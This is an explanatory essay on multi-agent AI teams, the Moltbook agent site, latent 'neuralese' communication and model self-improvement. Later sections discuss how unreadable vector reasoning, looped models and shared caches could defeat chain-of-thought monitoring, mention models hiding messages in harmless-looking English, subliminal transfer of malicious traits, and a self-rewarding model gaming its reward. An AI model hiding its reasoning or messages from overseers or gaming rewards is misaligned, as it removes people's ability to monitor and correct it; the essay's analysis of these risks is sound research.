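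Agents that belong to different companies also need a common format. Google announced one in 2025, the Agent2Agent protocol, which lets agents coordinate directly without a person in between (Li, 2026, *The Moltbook Illusion*). It connects agents to each other roughly as MCP connects them to tools. An agent publishes a "card" that lists its skills and its address. Other agents can then send it tasks and receive updates, for example when it has finished or needs more information. An agent can still misunderstand a message that the protocol delivers.

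### A search and a proof

Suppose a user wants the directors of ten companies, and each company takes an agent ten minutes. One agent needs 100 minutes. A lead agent with ten workers needs perhaps 15, including five to hand out the work and combine the results. If each search has a 90 per cent chance of being right, all ten will be right only 35 per cent of the time. But a mistake about one company doesn't affect the other nine, so a worker can redo that search alone. If the lead agent can recognise a bad list and have a worker try again, each search has a 99 per cent chance of being right within two attempts, and all ten will be right 90 per cent of the time.

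Dividing a ten-step proof among agents doesn't speed it up if each step uses the exact result of the one before. The second agent can't start until the first has finished, so ten agents take as long as one, plus the time for nine handovers. If each handover has a 5 per cent chance of dropping a condition that a later step needs, all nine will succeed only 63 per cent of the time. A single agent needs no handovers and can still see its earlier steps. Extra agents can help without dividing up the proof, by trying different approaches or checking each other's work.

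Most work lies between these extremes. If n agents can share a fraction p of the work and the rest has to happen in order, the team is faster than one agent by a factor of

1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ n)

Amdahl's law, which comes from computer design, gives how much faster a team can finish a task by sharing the work. Ten agents finish 5.3 times as fast as one if they can share 90 per cent of the work, but only 1.8 times as fast if they can share half. The formula ignores the time agents spend communicating, so real teams are slower than it predicts.

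### Teams against single agents

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a successful team. A lead agent running Claude Opus 4 planned the research and started several workers running the smaller Claude Sonnet 4, which searched in parallel. On Anthropic's internal test, the team did 90.2 per cent better than Opus 4 on its own. One task was to find all the board members of the information-technology companies in the S&P 500. The team split up the list and found the answer, while the single agent failed after slow, sequential searches.

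The team also used far more computation. Anthropic's agents typically use about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and its teams use about 15 times as many, so a team uses nearly four times as many as a single agent. On BrowseComp, the number of tokens alone explained 80 per cent of the variation in scores, and Anthropic says that teams work mainly because they help to use enough tokens. A team is still useful when one agent can't fit all the material into its context, but these results don't show that dividing the work achieves more per token.

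In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues at Google (2025) tried to isolate the effect of how agents are arranged. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team: agents whose answers the software simply joined together, agents working under a lead agent, agents that debated, and a mixture of the last two. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, with the same tools and prompts throughout, and allowed the single agent more turns to make up for working alone. The revised study covers 260 combinations of model, arrangement and test. The table shows average scores, with each team's result as a percentage change from the single agent's score.

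| Test | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis (Finance Agent) | 34.9 per cent | +81 | +57 |
| Web research (BrowseComp-Plus) | 31.8 per cent | +9 | −35 |
| Office tasks (Workbench) | 62.9 per cent | +6 | −11 |
| Command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench) | 34.4 per cent | +2 | −19 |
| Fixing software bugs (SWE-bench Verified) | 52.2 per cent | −2 | −15 |
| Planning in Minecraft (PlanCraft) | 56.8 per cent | −39 | −70 |

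The logs show that finance and Minecraft had such different results because finance tasks have parts that agents can usefully work on separately. When a team assesses a merger, one agent can read the news, another can read the company's official filings, and a third can look at the effect on operations. In Minecraft, a single agent made a stone wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, putting six blocks on the grid and crafting the wall. The team assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to do the crafting, although only the third was needed.

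Kim and colleagues also found that teams tended to do worse than a single agent once the single agent scored above about 45 per cent. This threshold is a rough guide at best, because debate improved results on the office tasks, where the single agent scored 63 per cent, and teams gained little on command-line tasks, where it scored 34 per cent. If the pattern holds, though, better models will make teams unnecessary for many of today's tasks, and teams will be worth using mainly on tasks that are still hard.

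Even with turns matched, the teams used 58 to 515 per cent more tokens than the single agent. Teams with a lead agent used nearly four times as many, about the same ratio as at Anthropic. The extra tokens make the teams' losses more striking, and may account for some of the gain in finance.

Two researchers at Stanford removed most of that doubt for one kind of question. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, gave one agent and five kinds of team the same limit on thinking tokens, which a team had to share among its members. The questions required several facts in sequence, such as finding a film's director and then the director's birthplace. These are the average scores across four models and two sets of questions:

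| Limit on thinking tokens | Single agent | Workers in sequence | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0 per cent | 36.4 per cent | 37.0 per cent |
| 1,000 | 41.8 per cent | 37.9 per cent | 38.8 per cent |
| 10,000 | 42.6 per cent | 38.7 per cent | 42.0 per cent |

At 100 tokens the models hardly reasoned. When they had enough tokens to reason usefully, the single agent did better than debate, though at 10,000 tokens debate did almost as well.

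Tran and Kiela explain the result with a theorem from information theory. Let Y be the right answer, C everything in the single agent's context and M a message that an agent writes from C. Then

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. A summary can't contain more information about the answer than the text it summarises. The theorem says what an ideal reader could do, however, and models read long or confusing text badly. When Tran and Kiela replaced 70 per cent of the context with random tokens, the workers in sequence did better than the single agent. The argument also assumes that one agent could have had all of C, which isn't true when ten workers each read a different pile of documents.

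Voting among separate attempts is a simple alternative to debate that uses less computation. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, re-examined nine studies and found 123 cases in which a team had beaten a single attempt and the study also reported a result for several attempts without communication. In 53 of those cases, the team had no advantage over the several attempts. In one of the studies, a single attempt was right 67 per cent of the time, a debate among five agents 71.5 per cent, and a vote on the five agents' first answers, before they had read each other's, 74.7 per cent. Debating therefore made the agents less accurate than voting on their first answers would have. Six of the nine studies were sceptical audits, so this collection probably leans against teams. Voting also only works when answers are short enough to compare.

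### How teams fail

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) identifies 14 kinds of failure in the logs of seven systems for building teams of agents. Two of the systems, ChatDev and MetaGPT, simulate a software company, with agents in roles such as chief executive, programmer and tester. About 42 per cent of the failures came from how people had specified the task or designed the system, 37 per cent from poor coordination between agents, and 21 per cent from poor checking of the result. The published version of the paper extends the collection to more than 1,600 logs. A language model that agreed well with human experts labelled most of them. The models studied are from 2024 and earlier, so the percentages are out of date, but later studies have found the same kinds of failure.

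Teams of agents can fail when one agent doesn't pass on information that another needs. In an example from Cemri and colleagues, an agent in charge of a phone app had information showing that the username must be a phone number, but the supervising agent sent it an email address. The phone agent didn't report the problem, the supervisor didn't request clarification, and the login kept failing.

Irrelevant text also lowers accuracy. In *Agent Primitives*, Jin, Kuang and colleagues (2026) took 100 maths problems that a small model had solved and gave its working to a second copy to finish. The copy solved all 100. It solved 73 when the working included three sentences from unrelated problems, and 40 when it included 25 such sentences. They propose that agents pass on internal states instead of text.

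Workers usually duplicate each other's work because their instructions are vague. When an early version of Anthropic's lead agent gave its workers the instruction to research "the semiconductor shortage", one worker covered the 2021 car-chip crisis while two others covered the same 2025 supply chains. Some early versions started 50 workers for a simple question. Anthropic reduced these problems by instructing the lead agent to give every worker a goal, an output format and clear boundaries, and by adding rules on how many workers to use for a question.

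Agreement on a shared mistake is the hardest failure to notice. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi had five copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, debate 250 exam questions. All five agreed on a wrong answer for 16.4 per cent of the questions, compared with 2.4 per cent when five copies answered separately. A user who trusted unanimous answers would be misled much more often by the debate. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes two ways this can happen in forecasting. In one case, criticism from the other agents made a correct minority give in. In another, later agents reported a confident probability without checking that the earlier ones had found any real evidence.

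Another of Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's tests combined lost context with false agreement. Five agents had to choose the best of four candidates. They all saw four facts that favoured the wrong candidate, and each also saw two of the six facts that favoured the right one. They needed to pool their facts, but all five mentioned all their private facts in only 6 per cent of cases. After debating, they chose correctly 18 per cent of the time, which is worse than guessing. A single agent with all the facts was right 92.5 per cent of the time and used about a thirtieth of the tokens. A stronger model would probably share more, but people make the same mistake in committees, so I don't expect the problem to disappear by itself.

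### Training an agent to lead

In most of these experiments, the models had not been specially trained to run a team. Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, has tried to train models to do this. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) calls Kimi K2.5 the best-documented commercial case. Moonshot used reinforcement learning to train its lead agent to divide a task among up to 100 workers, which together take up to 1,500 steps. K2.5's successor, K2.6, can run 300 workers.

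Rewarding the lead agent for using many workers would encourage it to start them for no reason. Moonshot therefore counts "critical steps", the steps on the slowest path through the job. If three workers run at the same time and take 10, 12 and 20 steps, that stage counts as 20. Splitting a task lowers the count only if it shortens the longest piece of work.

The training taught Kimi to use many workers, but not necessarily to use them well. *SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models as lead agents on 400 tasks. The lead agent couldn't use tools or answer by itself, and every model chose its workers from the same pool. Kimi K2.5 kept the most workers running at once but came ninth, with an average score of 32.8. GPT-5.4 came first with 50.5. Kimi did well at tracing the causes of computer failures and at a treasure hunt, but badly at filling in a large table from web searches,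 even though that task is easy to divide. The pool contained no Kimi models, so having to use unfamiliar models as workers may have lowered its scores.

Across all ten models, combining the workers' results was the weakest step. Tran and Kiela found 23 similar failures in their logs, in which a team of Gemini agents wrote down the right answer while thinking but left it out of the final answer. Training can probably improve this step, since just adding lessons from earlier runs to the lead agent's prompt raised scores on several SwarmBench tasks.

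### From a team to a company

A company of 200,000 agents would contain about 20 billion pairs, so its agents couldn't all talk to each other. If each agent directed ten others, the company would need six levels below the top, and information from the bottom could pass through six summaries on its way up. Amdahl's law also limits the speed of a team. If 5 per cent of the work has to be done in sequence, the team can't finish more than 20 times faster than a single agent, however many agents it has.

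In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), small teams of agents built web applications. The number of tokens used per agent fell as the team grew to about eight agents, then rose again, while the total kept rising. The best team size surely depends on the project and the model, and token counts don't measure the quality of the software. But a company can't assume that the 1,000th agent will contribute as much as the tenth.

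*AI 2027* allows for this, since the 200,000 AI copies in its scenario speed up research only fourfold. The Navier–Stokes proof shows that thousands of agents can contribute to one result, at least when they can test ideas separately and check the answer. It doesn't show that they could run a company, where departments depend on each other and nobody can check most decisions by computer. Kokotajlo's more modest prediction has already come true for work that is easy to divide.

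### What agents did on Moltbook

Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents with no common employer or task, opened on 28 January 2026. More than 150,000 agents registered within three days. Some appeared to found a religion, "Crustafarianism", declare humanity obsolete and invent a private language. The security company Wiz then found that about 17,000 human accounts controlled the site's claimed 1.5 million agents, and that a security hole let people post as any agent.

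Li used the timing of posts to separate human prompting from automatic posting. Most Moltbook agents ran on OpenClaw, software that wakes an agent every few hours to read the site and perhaps post. An agent left alone should therefore post at fairly regular intervals, and a person prompting it to post would make them less regular. For each of 9,838 agents with at least five posts, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by the average gap. The ratio was below 0.5 for 15.3 per cent of the agents, which suggests they ran by themselves, and above 1 for 54.8 per cent, which suggests human prompting. The rest were unclear.

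None of the six viral episodes that Li traced began with a clearly autonomous agent. Four showed signs of human involvement, one resulted from the site's design and one was mixed. Four accounts wrote 32 per cent of all comments.

The timing of an agent's posts is an imperfect guide to whether a person directed them. Someone can write a manifesto for an agent to post on schedule, and an unreliable computer can make an autonomous agent post irregularly. *When Agents Talk* (2026) points out that even an agent left to run on its own follows a personality and a list of interests that its owner wrote. Real incidents of harmful coordination have usually involved people too. For example, operators used Moltbook agents to spread spam and malicious instructions.

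The agents that seemed to run by themselves were much less exciting. They rarely commented back, and nearly 94 per cent of comments were direct replies to a post rather than to another comment. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) found that the network of contacts was shaped like human networks, but many kinds of network have that shape.

*Form Without Function* (2026) used changes in the site's instructions to separate the effects of the instructions from those of the underlying models. Strict new rules changed the amount of posting and spam overnight, so the instructions were driving both. The flattering tone and uniform vocabulary stayed the same, which suggests that the models were responsible for them. Agents did respond to each other in some ways. *MoltNet* (2026), which followed 148,000 agents for a month, found that they posted more after receiving many upvotes, drifted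 away from the personalities their owners had given them and objected when others broke a community's customs. Hostile posts drew more hostile replies, but the agents usually dropped the argument before it escalated.

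## Will models exchange internal states instead of words?

When one agent summarises what it has read for another, it leaves things out, and the other agent has to wait while it writes. Agents could avoid both problems by exchanging the numbers that a model computes before it picks a word. *AI 2027* predicts that leading models will do this. In March 2027 of its scenario, OpenBrain's Agent-3 begins to reason in neuralese, feeding vectors (long lists of numbers) back into itself instead of writing every thought down. Its long-term memories are also vectors. Some last for a single task, and others are shared by all the agents that work for the same person or company, so one copy can leave information for another without putting it into words. By September, the neuralese of the next model, Agent-4, is as incomprehensible to Agent-3 as Agent-3's is to people.

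### How much a vector can hold

At the end of a forward pass, the model picks one token. If the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, that choice carries at most log₂(100,000) = 16.6 bits, about as much as a single sixteen-bit number inside the network. The vector from which the model picks the token might contain 4,096 such numbers, which can hold 4,096 × 16 = 65,536 bits. Feeding back the vector instead of the token would multiply the capacity by about 3,900.

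In practice, a token carries less than 16.6 bits, because the model usually gives most of the probability to a few likely tokens. If it gives one token a 90 per cent chance and spreads the rest evenly over the others, the choice carries about 2 bits on average.

But a vector's capacity is only an upper limit on the useful information it carries. If an intermediate result is 1,776, a token or two can pass it on exactly, and a vector can't do better. Later layers also respond in much the same way to slightly different vectors, so many of a vector's 65,536 bits don't affect what the model does. Words even have an advantage, because choosing a token rounds off small errors that a vector would pass on and that can build up over hundreds of steps.

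Information passes from one forward pass to the next through attention as well as through tokens. Attention is the part of the network that lets each token draw on the internal states computed for earlier ones. But layer 40 can use only what the first 39 layers computed for those tokens. A result from a higher layer can reach the lower layers of a later pass only through a token, and neuralese would remove this bottleneck.

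The extra room in a vector should help most when the model hasn't yet settled on one line of reasoning. *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes how a vector can keep several lines open, whereas writing a token keeps a calculation precise but commits the model to one line, which may be wrong.

### Feeding a model its own states

Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, tested a method called Coconut ("chain of continuous thought"), in which a model reasons with vectors instead of words. Normally a model turns its final vector into a token, and that token's own vector goes into the first layer as the next input. Coconut skips the token and feeds the final vector back in. After a set number of these continuous thoughts, the model returns to writing words.

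No existing text shows what a good continuous thought looks like, so the researchers introduced continuous thoughts gradually. They first trained the model on problems with written reasoning steps. Then they replaced the first step with one or two continuous thoughts, then the first two steps, and so on until no written steps were left. At each stage they trained the model only to predict the remaining text. Without this gradual training, the model did no better with continuous thoughts than when it answered immediately.

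The model was GPT-2, which by 2024 was five years old and tiny compared with newer models. The two tests were GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and ProsQA, a set of logic puzzles about invented categories ("every lempus is a ...") in which the model has to find a chain of links among many dead ends.

| Method | GSM8K | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate answer | 16.5 per cent | 76.7 per cent |
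| Written reasoning | 42.9 per cent | 77.5 per cent |
| Coconut | 34.1 per cent | 97.0 per cent |
| Blank tokens, with Coconut's gradual training | 24.1 per cent | 96.6 per cent |

Hao and colleagues made the model switch to words early, which let them measure the probability it gave to each path. In one puzzle, after a single continuous thought, it spread the probability over several categories, with 33 per cent on the most likely. After two, it gave 87 per cent to a category that followed from one of the less likely ones. A model that had written down the most likely category after the first step would have had to backtrack.

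The models in the last row of the table had the same gradual training but received identical blank tokens in place of vectors. They did almost as well on ProsQA, so most of the gain there came from the training, not the continuous thoughts. The vectors did help on the school problems, where blank tokens scored 10 points lower. Written reasoning scored higher still on those problems, but it used three times as many tokens.

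Coconut is also slow to train. An ordinary model can learn from all 1,000 tokens of a text in one parallel pass, because the text already supplies the input at every position. With continuous thoughts, each input is the output of the previous pass, so n thoughts require n + 1 sequential passes. That is manageable for six thoughts but very slow for 10,000. AI 2027, a scenario published in 2025, offered the guess that leading companies had not adopted neuralese because the gain was too small to justify the slower training.

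They expected the trade-off to improve by April 2027, partly because reinforcement learning would make up more of the training. During reinforcement learning, the model has to generate its attempts one token at a time anyway, so neuralese adds less time there. But the attempts at a task have to differ, and they normally do because the model picks its tokens partly at random. Feeding a vector straight back involves no random choice, so all the attempts would begin with identical reasoning unless the developer added noise.

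### Passing a cache to another model

A model can also give its internal states to a different model, usually by sharing its key-value cache. For each token, every layer computes a key, which works like a label, and a value, which holds the information. When the layer processes a later token, it computes a query from that token, compares it with all the earlier keys, and takes a weighted average of the values, giving the most weight to those whose keys match best. The software stores the keys and values in the cache so that it doesn't have to compute them again for every new token.

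In Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, the key-value cache holds 73,728 numbers for every token, or about 147 kilobytes. If a research agent running on that model reads 50,000 tokens of web pages, its cache takes up more than 7 gigabytes, while a 300-token report on those pages takes up about a kilobyte of text. Sending whole caches is therefore much more practical between neighbouring chips than across the internet.

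Copies of the same model can use each other's caches directly. Two different models can't, because each has its own way of representing things in numbers, so a smaller network called an adapter has to translate. Fu, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Cache-to-Cache*, trained adapters that work like this:

1. Both models read the same question, and each builds its own cache.
2. For each layer of the receiving model, the adapter takes that layer's cache and the cache of a matching layer in the sending model, and computes an adjustment.
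3. A learned switch for each layer determines whether to add the adjustment.
4. The receiving model writes the answer using its adjusted cache. The sending model writes nothing.

Training keeps the weights of both models fixed and changes only the adapter, so that the receiving model becomes more likely to produce the right text.

The tests of Cache-to-Cache used four sets of multiple-choice questions and models with about half a billion to 14 billion weights. Its average accuracy was 6.4 to 14.2 per cent higher than that of single models and about 3.1 to 5.4 per cent higher than when the sending model wrote a message. It was also about 2.5 times faster than text on average. In one pairing of very small models, the text exchange took 1.6 seconds per question, including 1.3 seconds for the sending model to write an 80-token message, while Cache-to-Cache took less than half a second.

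An experiment with a single model shows that the cached states for a piece of text can contain information that the text itself does not. Fu and colleagues had a model read some worked examples and then a question, and deleted the examples' part of the cache before the model answered. Accuracy was 62.3 per cent, compared with 58.4 per cent when the model had never read the examples and 63.4 per cent when they stayed in the cache. The cached states for the question evidently contained most of the useful information from the examples.

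Cache-to-Cache has two practical drawbacks. Its adapter can be nearly half the size of the two models combined, and both models have to read the same input, whereas agents usually communicate because they have read different things. *Latent Cache Flow* (Rossi, Raghunath and Wu, 2026) addressed both drawbacks. It compressed the keys and values through a narrow shared layer, which cut the adapter to about 4 per cent of its former size. With models of 0.5 and 0.6 billion weights, average accuracy on multiple-choice questions rose from 29.1 to 31.9 per cent.

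One test gave different inputs to two copies of a 0.6-billion-weight model, splitting ten paragraphs between them so that each copy had one of the two paragraphs needed to answer a question. The sender compressed its cache into a short summary of vectors. The receiver gave exactly the right answer 25.3 per cent of the time with this summary, compared with 20.5 per cent with a text message of up to 200 tokens. It also started answering 8.5 times sooner with the summary than with the text.

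The accuracy comparison is biased towards the cache, though, because Rossi and colleagues trained the adapter on similar questions, while the models that exchanged text had no such practice. A receiver that had read all ten paragraphs was right only 16.8 per cent of the time, so the cache summary must have done more than supply the missing paragraph. Some of the gain probably came from the adapter teaching the receiver how to answer.

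Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *See What I See, Know What I Think*, measured how much of a cache the receiver needs. They divided the cache of a 4-billion-weight model into 288 groups and sent only some of them to a second copy. If the second copy had also read the maths problem, 10 groups were enough for 88 per cent accuracy, against 92 per cent with all 288. If it hadn't, accuracy stayed low even with 150 groups, so a cache that has to replace the text must be nearly complete. When the receiver hadn't seen the input, caches sent through purpose-built adapters beat both text and Cache-to-Cache in 33 of 36 combinations of models and tests. These were all Qwen3 models, but transfer from a Mistral model to a Qwen model also worked.

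Translation between unrelated models has become much more accurate. Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *KV Cache Translation Across Heterogeneous Large Language Models*, used several translators and chose among them for each token. Across Llama, Gemma and Qwen models of 3 to 4 billion weights, the receiving models kept about 95 per cent of the accuracy they had when they read the text themselves. The best earlier method they compared scored about two thirds as high as the new one.

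Sometimes no adapter is necessary. In CacheFuse, described by Khare (2026), in *Think Before You Speak*, software simply blends the two caches:

blended cache = θ × sender's cache + (1 − θ) × receiver's cache

This works only if the caches have the same shape, as those of Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B do. With a roughly equal blend, Qwen3-4B's score on a set of science questions rose from 78.0 to 86.6 per cent, slightly above Qwen3-8B's 85.0. On those questions it started answering about 11 times sooner than with a text hint, but finished only about 1.5 times sooner, because it still had to write the answer. When the smaller model sent its cache to the larger one, the results were worse than with text hints on all four tests. Khare also reports results for the best value of θ on each test, which slightly overstates how well the method works.

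Separate adapters become unwieldy as the number of models grows. Ten models would need 90, one for each direction between each pair. In *Latent Space Communication via K-V Cache Alignment*, Dery, Yahav and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) gave each model one translator into a common format and one out of it, so ten models would need 20. They have shown this only for models with 100 to 400 million weights.

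All these models are far smaller than the leading ones, and most of the tasks require only a single short answer. The experiments show that caches can save time and carry information that a brief message leaves out, but not that a team of strong agents working for several hours would do better by exchanging caches than by writing long reports and asking each other questions. Caches are of little use between companies that sell access to their models but keep the internal states private. If leading models begin to communicate this way, the first to do so will probably be copies of one model inside one company.

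### Learning through shared weights

Copies of a model can share what they learn through a third channel, their common weights. Steinhardt's GPT2030 forecast credits this argument to Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. Each copy computes a change to the weights from its own experience, and the company averages these changes and applies the result to every copy. All the copies would then improve together, whereas a person who learns to diagnose a rare disease has to teach it to each colleague.

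A million copies that each gain a day of experience gain about 2,700 years in total. Steinhardt used the round figure of 2,500. He estimated the number of copies in two ways. The chips that trained GPT2030 could run about 1.5 million copies at human speed, and serving 250 million daily users, each asking for a few minutes' worth of text, would require about a million.

The model wouldn't necessarily gain 2,500 years of learning from 2,500 years of experience gathered in a day. Averaging the changes from a million copies reduces the random error by a factor of about 1,000, the square root of a million, but the model still takes only one step in the improved direction. Once the error is small, more copies add very little. Steinhardt thought a million copies would be too few to reach that point, because developers already train on batches of millions of examples. Even so, many of the copies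 would handle similar requests that day.

In *AI 2027*, Agent-2 receives new weights every day. Companies have mostly saved what they learn from users for later versions, for several reasons. Conversations rarely come with a reliable score. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model excessively flattering, and it partly blamed training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. New training can also damage old skills, and a company that changes its model daily has to repeat its safety tests daily or skip them. Many business customers also don't allow companies to train on their data.

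Updating a model frequently is practical when the feedback is clear. In September 2025, Cursor, which makes a code editor, described how it updated its autocomplete model throughout the day using records of which suggestions programmers accepted. Autocomplete is a narrow skill that gets immediate feedback from users, unlike most of the work people give to agents.

Models can also pass on traits through training data that seems unrelated to those traits. Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues called this subliminal learning in July 2025. They told a model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers, then trained a second copy of the original model on those numbers. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal about 12 per cent of the time before training and about 60 per cent afterwards. Malicious behaviour spread the same way, even after the researchers removed numbers with bad associations,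 such as 666.

The effect largely disappeared when the two models started from different weights. When they start from the same weights, training one to imitate the other on any material tends to move its weights towards the other's, including those behind unrelated traits. Cloud, Le and colleagues proved a version of this for a single small training step. Putting the numbers in the second model's prompt did not pass on the trait, so agents don't pick up each other's traits this way when they exchange messages. The risk is greatest when a company trains a new model on the output of a close relative, because removing every suspicious word may not remove the trait.

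### Will leading models adopt neuralese?

Besides the training cost, the strongest reason against neuralese is that people couldn't read it. A model that needs a long chain of thought to solve a hard problem also needs one to plan something harmful, and a person or another model can check what it writes. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that checking this reasoning can be far more effective than watching only actions and answers. In July 2025 Tomek Korbak and colleagues, including researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, called readable reasoning a fragile opportunity and urged developers to study how to preserve it. Readable reasoning also has commercial value because developers can use it to find out why an agent failed.

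These arguments became urgent in September 2026, when The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra, used "recurrent depth". In *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, Hashim (2026) describes the alarm among safety researchers. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, said that if the report was true, this might be the worst development for AI safety so far.

In a model with recurrent depth, the data go through some of the layers more than once before the model chooses a token. Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese* describes a four-layer model that runs layers 2 and 3 three times, in the order 1, 2, 3, 2, 3, 2, 3, 4. It does eight layers of processing with the weights of four. Such a model can do more processing between tokens, but it still has to write a token at the end of each pass, whereas Coconut can do many passes without writing anything.

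OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the depth of Astra's computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) adds that OpenAI researchers said they had limited the looping to keep the model's reasoning readable. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about machine learning, points out that a bigger model can also do more in one pass and so may need fewer written steps. On this view, Astra continues a trend toward doing more computation in each pass, which nobody had objected to before.

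But depth may be a poor measure of how much a model can work out silently. *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth* reports tests in which OpenAI's models had to answer without any written reasoning. The tasks on which Astra succeeded half the time were about four times as long as those for the next best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and seven times as long as those for GPT-4. If Astra is at most twice as deep as GPT-4, something other than depth must account for much of that difference. It could be better training, since a more knowledgeable model needs fewer steps.

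Depending on how it stores its cache, a looped model could also carry silent reasoning from one token to the next. If it keeps only the keys and values from the last time through the repeated layers, those layers can read late results from earlier tokens the first time through on the next token. The model can then extend a line of thought across tokens without putting it into words, so a limit on the depth of each pass would not limit the length of the silent reasoning. Outsiders can't easily check whether Astra works this way. When Hashim's publication asked for details, OpenAI referred it back to Pachocki's statement.

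A forecast about neuralese has to distinguish a slightly deeper model from one that thinks without words. *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* puts the threshold at 10,000 sequential operations with no text in between, and says that reasoning models do up to 500 in a forward pass. Twice that would be a tenth of the threshold. So if Pachocki's figure captures everything that matters, Astra is far from the scenario's Agent-3.

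Looping a model indefinitely also has drawbacks. According to Astral Codex Ten, models learn to reason in words largely from the enormous amount of human reasoning in their training text, and no comparable body of neuralese exists. Longer loops also use computation that could go towards more written steps. Coconut's results also favour written reasoning, because it needed written working to learn from and still did worse at maths than models that reasoned in writing.

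A leading model seems unlikely to reason, remember and send messages mainly in neuralese by March 2027, which is less than four months away. Deeper passes and shared caches between copies are more plausible, because companies can introduce them gradually and save money at each step. Whether companies stop there depends partly on how seriously they take their promises. At Astra's launch, Pachocki said that if OpenAI's ability to monitor its models fell too far, "We will withhold scaling until we can regain enough confidence", according to TechRadar's *Why is there so much worry about OpenAI Astra*. He didn't say what level would be too low, and the promise would be harder to keep if a competitor accepted less readable reasoning.

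Written reasoning may become less informative even if no company adopts neuralese. In November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that better basic training and some changes of architecture increased how much models can do without a chain of thought, while reinforcement learning and training on text written by models could increase their control over what they write in one. Both measures are imperfect, but OpenAI concludes that models will become harder to monitor as they get more capable. *AI 2027* also suggests that if neuralese doesn't arrive, models might learn to send each other hidden messages in English that looks harmless.

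## In what ways can a model improve itself?

In *AI 2027*, Agent-2 gets new weights every day, but that is only one of four different changes that people call self-improvement. Suppose a coding agent keeps submitting bug fixes without running the tests. There are four ways to fix this:

- A company could train the model's weights on runs in which it did test its work.
- The agent could edit its own scaffold so that the tests run automatically before it submits anything.
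- It could save a reminder to run the tests, which the scaffold would add to its next prompt.
- It could discover a better training method, so that its successor doesn't need the reminder.

A saved note helps immediately and uses almost no resources, while a better training method helps only when the company trains another model. All four kinds of self-improvement require a way to tell whether a change helped.

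### Training on its own answers

In March 2022 Eric Zelikman and colleagues showed that a model can learn from reasoning it wrote itself. Their method, STaR (short for "Self-Taught Reasoner"), needs thousands of questions with known answers but only a few worked solutions:

1. The model reads the worked solutions, then writes out its reasoning and an answer for each question.
2. Software keeps the attempts that end in the right answer.
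3. Where the model was wrong, it sees the right answer and tries to write reasoning that leads there. Software keeps the successful attempts.
4. The researchers train the original model on everything the software kept, then repeat the process with the improved model.

A model with 6 billion weights scored 72.5 per cent on a test of common sense, compared with 60 per cent when the researchers trained it to answer without reasoning. GPT-3, which is about 30 times larger and was also trained on the test's questions, scored only slightly higher than 72.5 per cent.

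Suppose a model gets 30 per cent of problems right. If it trains on all its answers, 30 per cent of its training data is right, so the training should not improve it. If it trains only on answers that a checker accepts, and the checker accepts every right answer and one wrong answer in ten, 81 per cent of the data is right. If the checker accepts half the wrong answers, the figure falls to 46 per cent. Even a perfect answer key lets some bad reasoning through. The questions in the common-sense test had five options, so a blind guess is right a fifth of the time.

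STaR still needs people to supply the questions. In May 2025 Andrew Zhao and colleagues removed that requirement with Absolute Zero, in which one model invents small programming puzzles and then tries to solve them. For example, it may have to predict a program's output, which the computer checks by running the program. If the model solves a puzzle in a share p of its attempts, it gets a reward of 1 − p for inventing it, or zero if it never solves it. The largest reward therefore goes to puzzles the model can only just solve, and these get harder as it improves.

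A month later Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues at MIT had a model write its own study notes. Their system, SEAL, gave the model a passage, trained it on the notes it wrote, and rewarded it for notes that helped it answer questions without the passage. The model answered 47 per cent of the questions correctly, compared with 33.5 per cent after training on the passage alone.

Training a model on its own unchecked text gradually makes it worse. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues demonstrated this in 2024 by training a series of models, each on text from the one before. Rare material disappeared first. If one document in a thousand mentions some fact, a sample of 1,000 documents has a 37 per cent chance of leaving it out, and a model trained only on that sample can't pass it on to the next. *From Vanishing Gradients to Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes this loss as well documented.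 Keeping the original human text in the training data largely prevents it.

A model that judges itself can also go wrong more suddenly. In 2025 Sheikh Shafayat and colleagues rewarded a model whenever its answer matched the majority of its own attempts. Accuracy rose at first and then collapsed, because the model could earn the full reward by giving the same wrong answer every time.

### An agent that edits its own code

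In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine, a program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove that the change will help. Such proofs are hopeless for a language-model agent. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with a test. The model's weights stay fixed, and only the code around it changes:

1. The archive starts with one simple coding agent, which can run commands and can view or overwrite whole files.
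2. In each round, software picks a parent from the archive.
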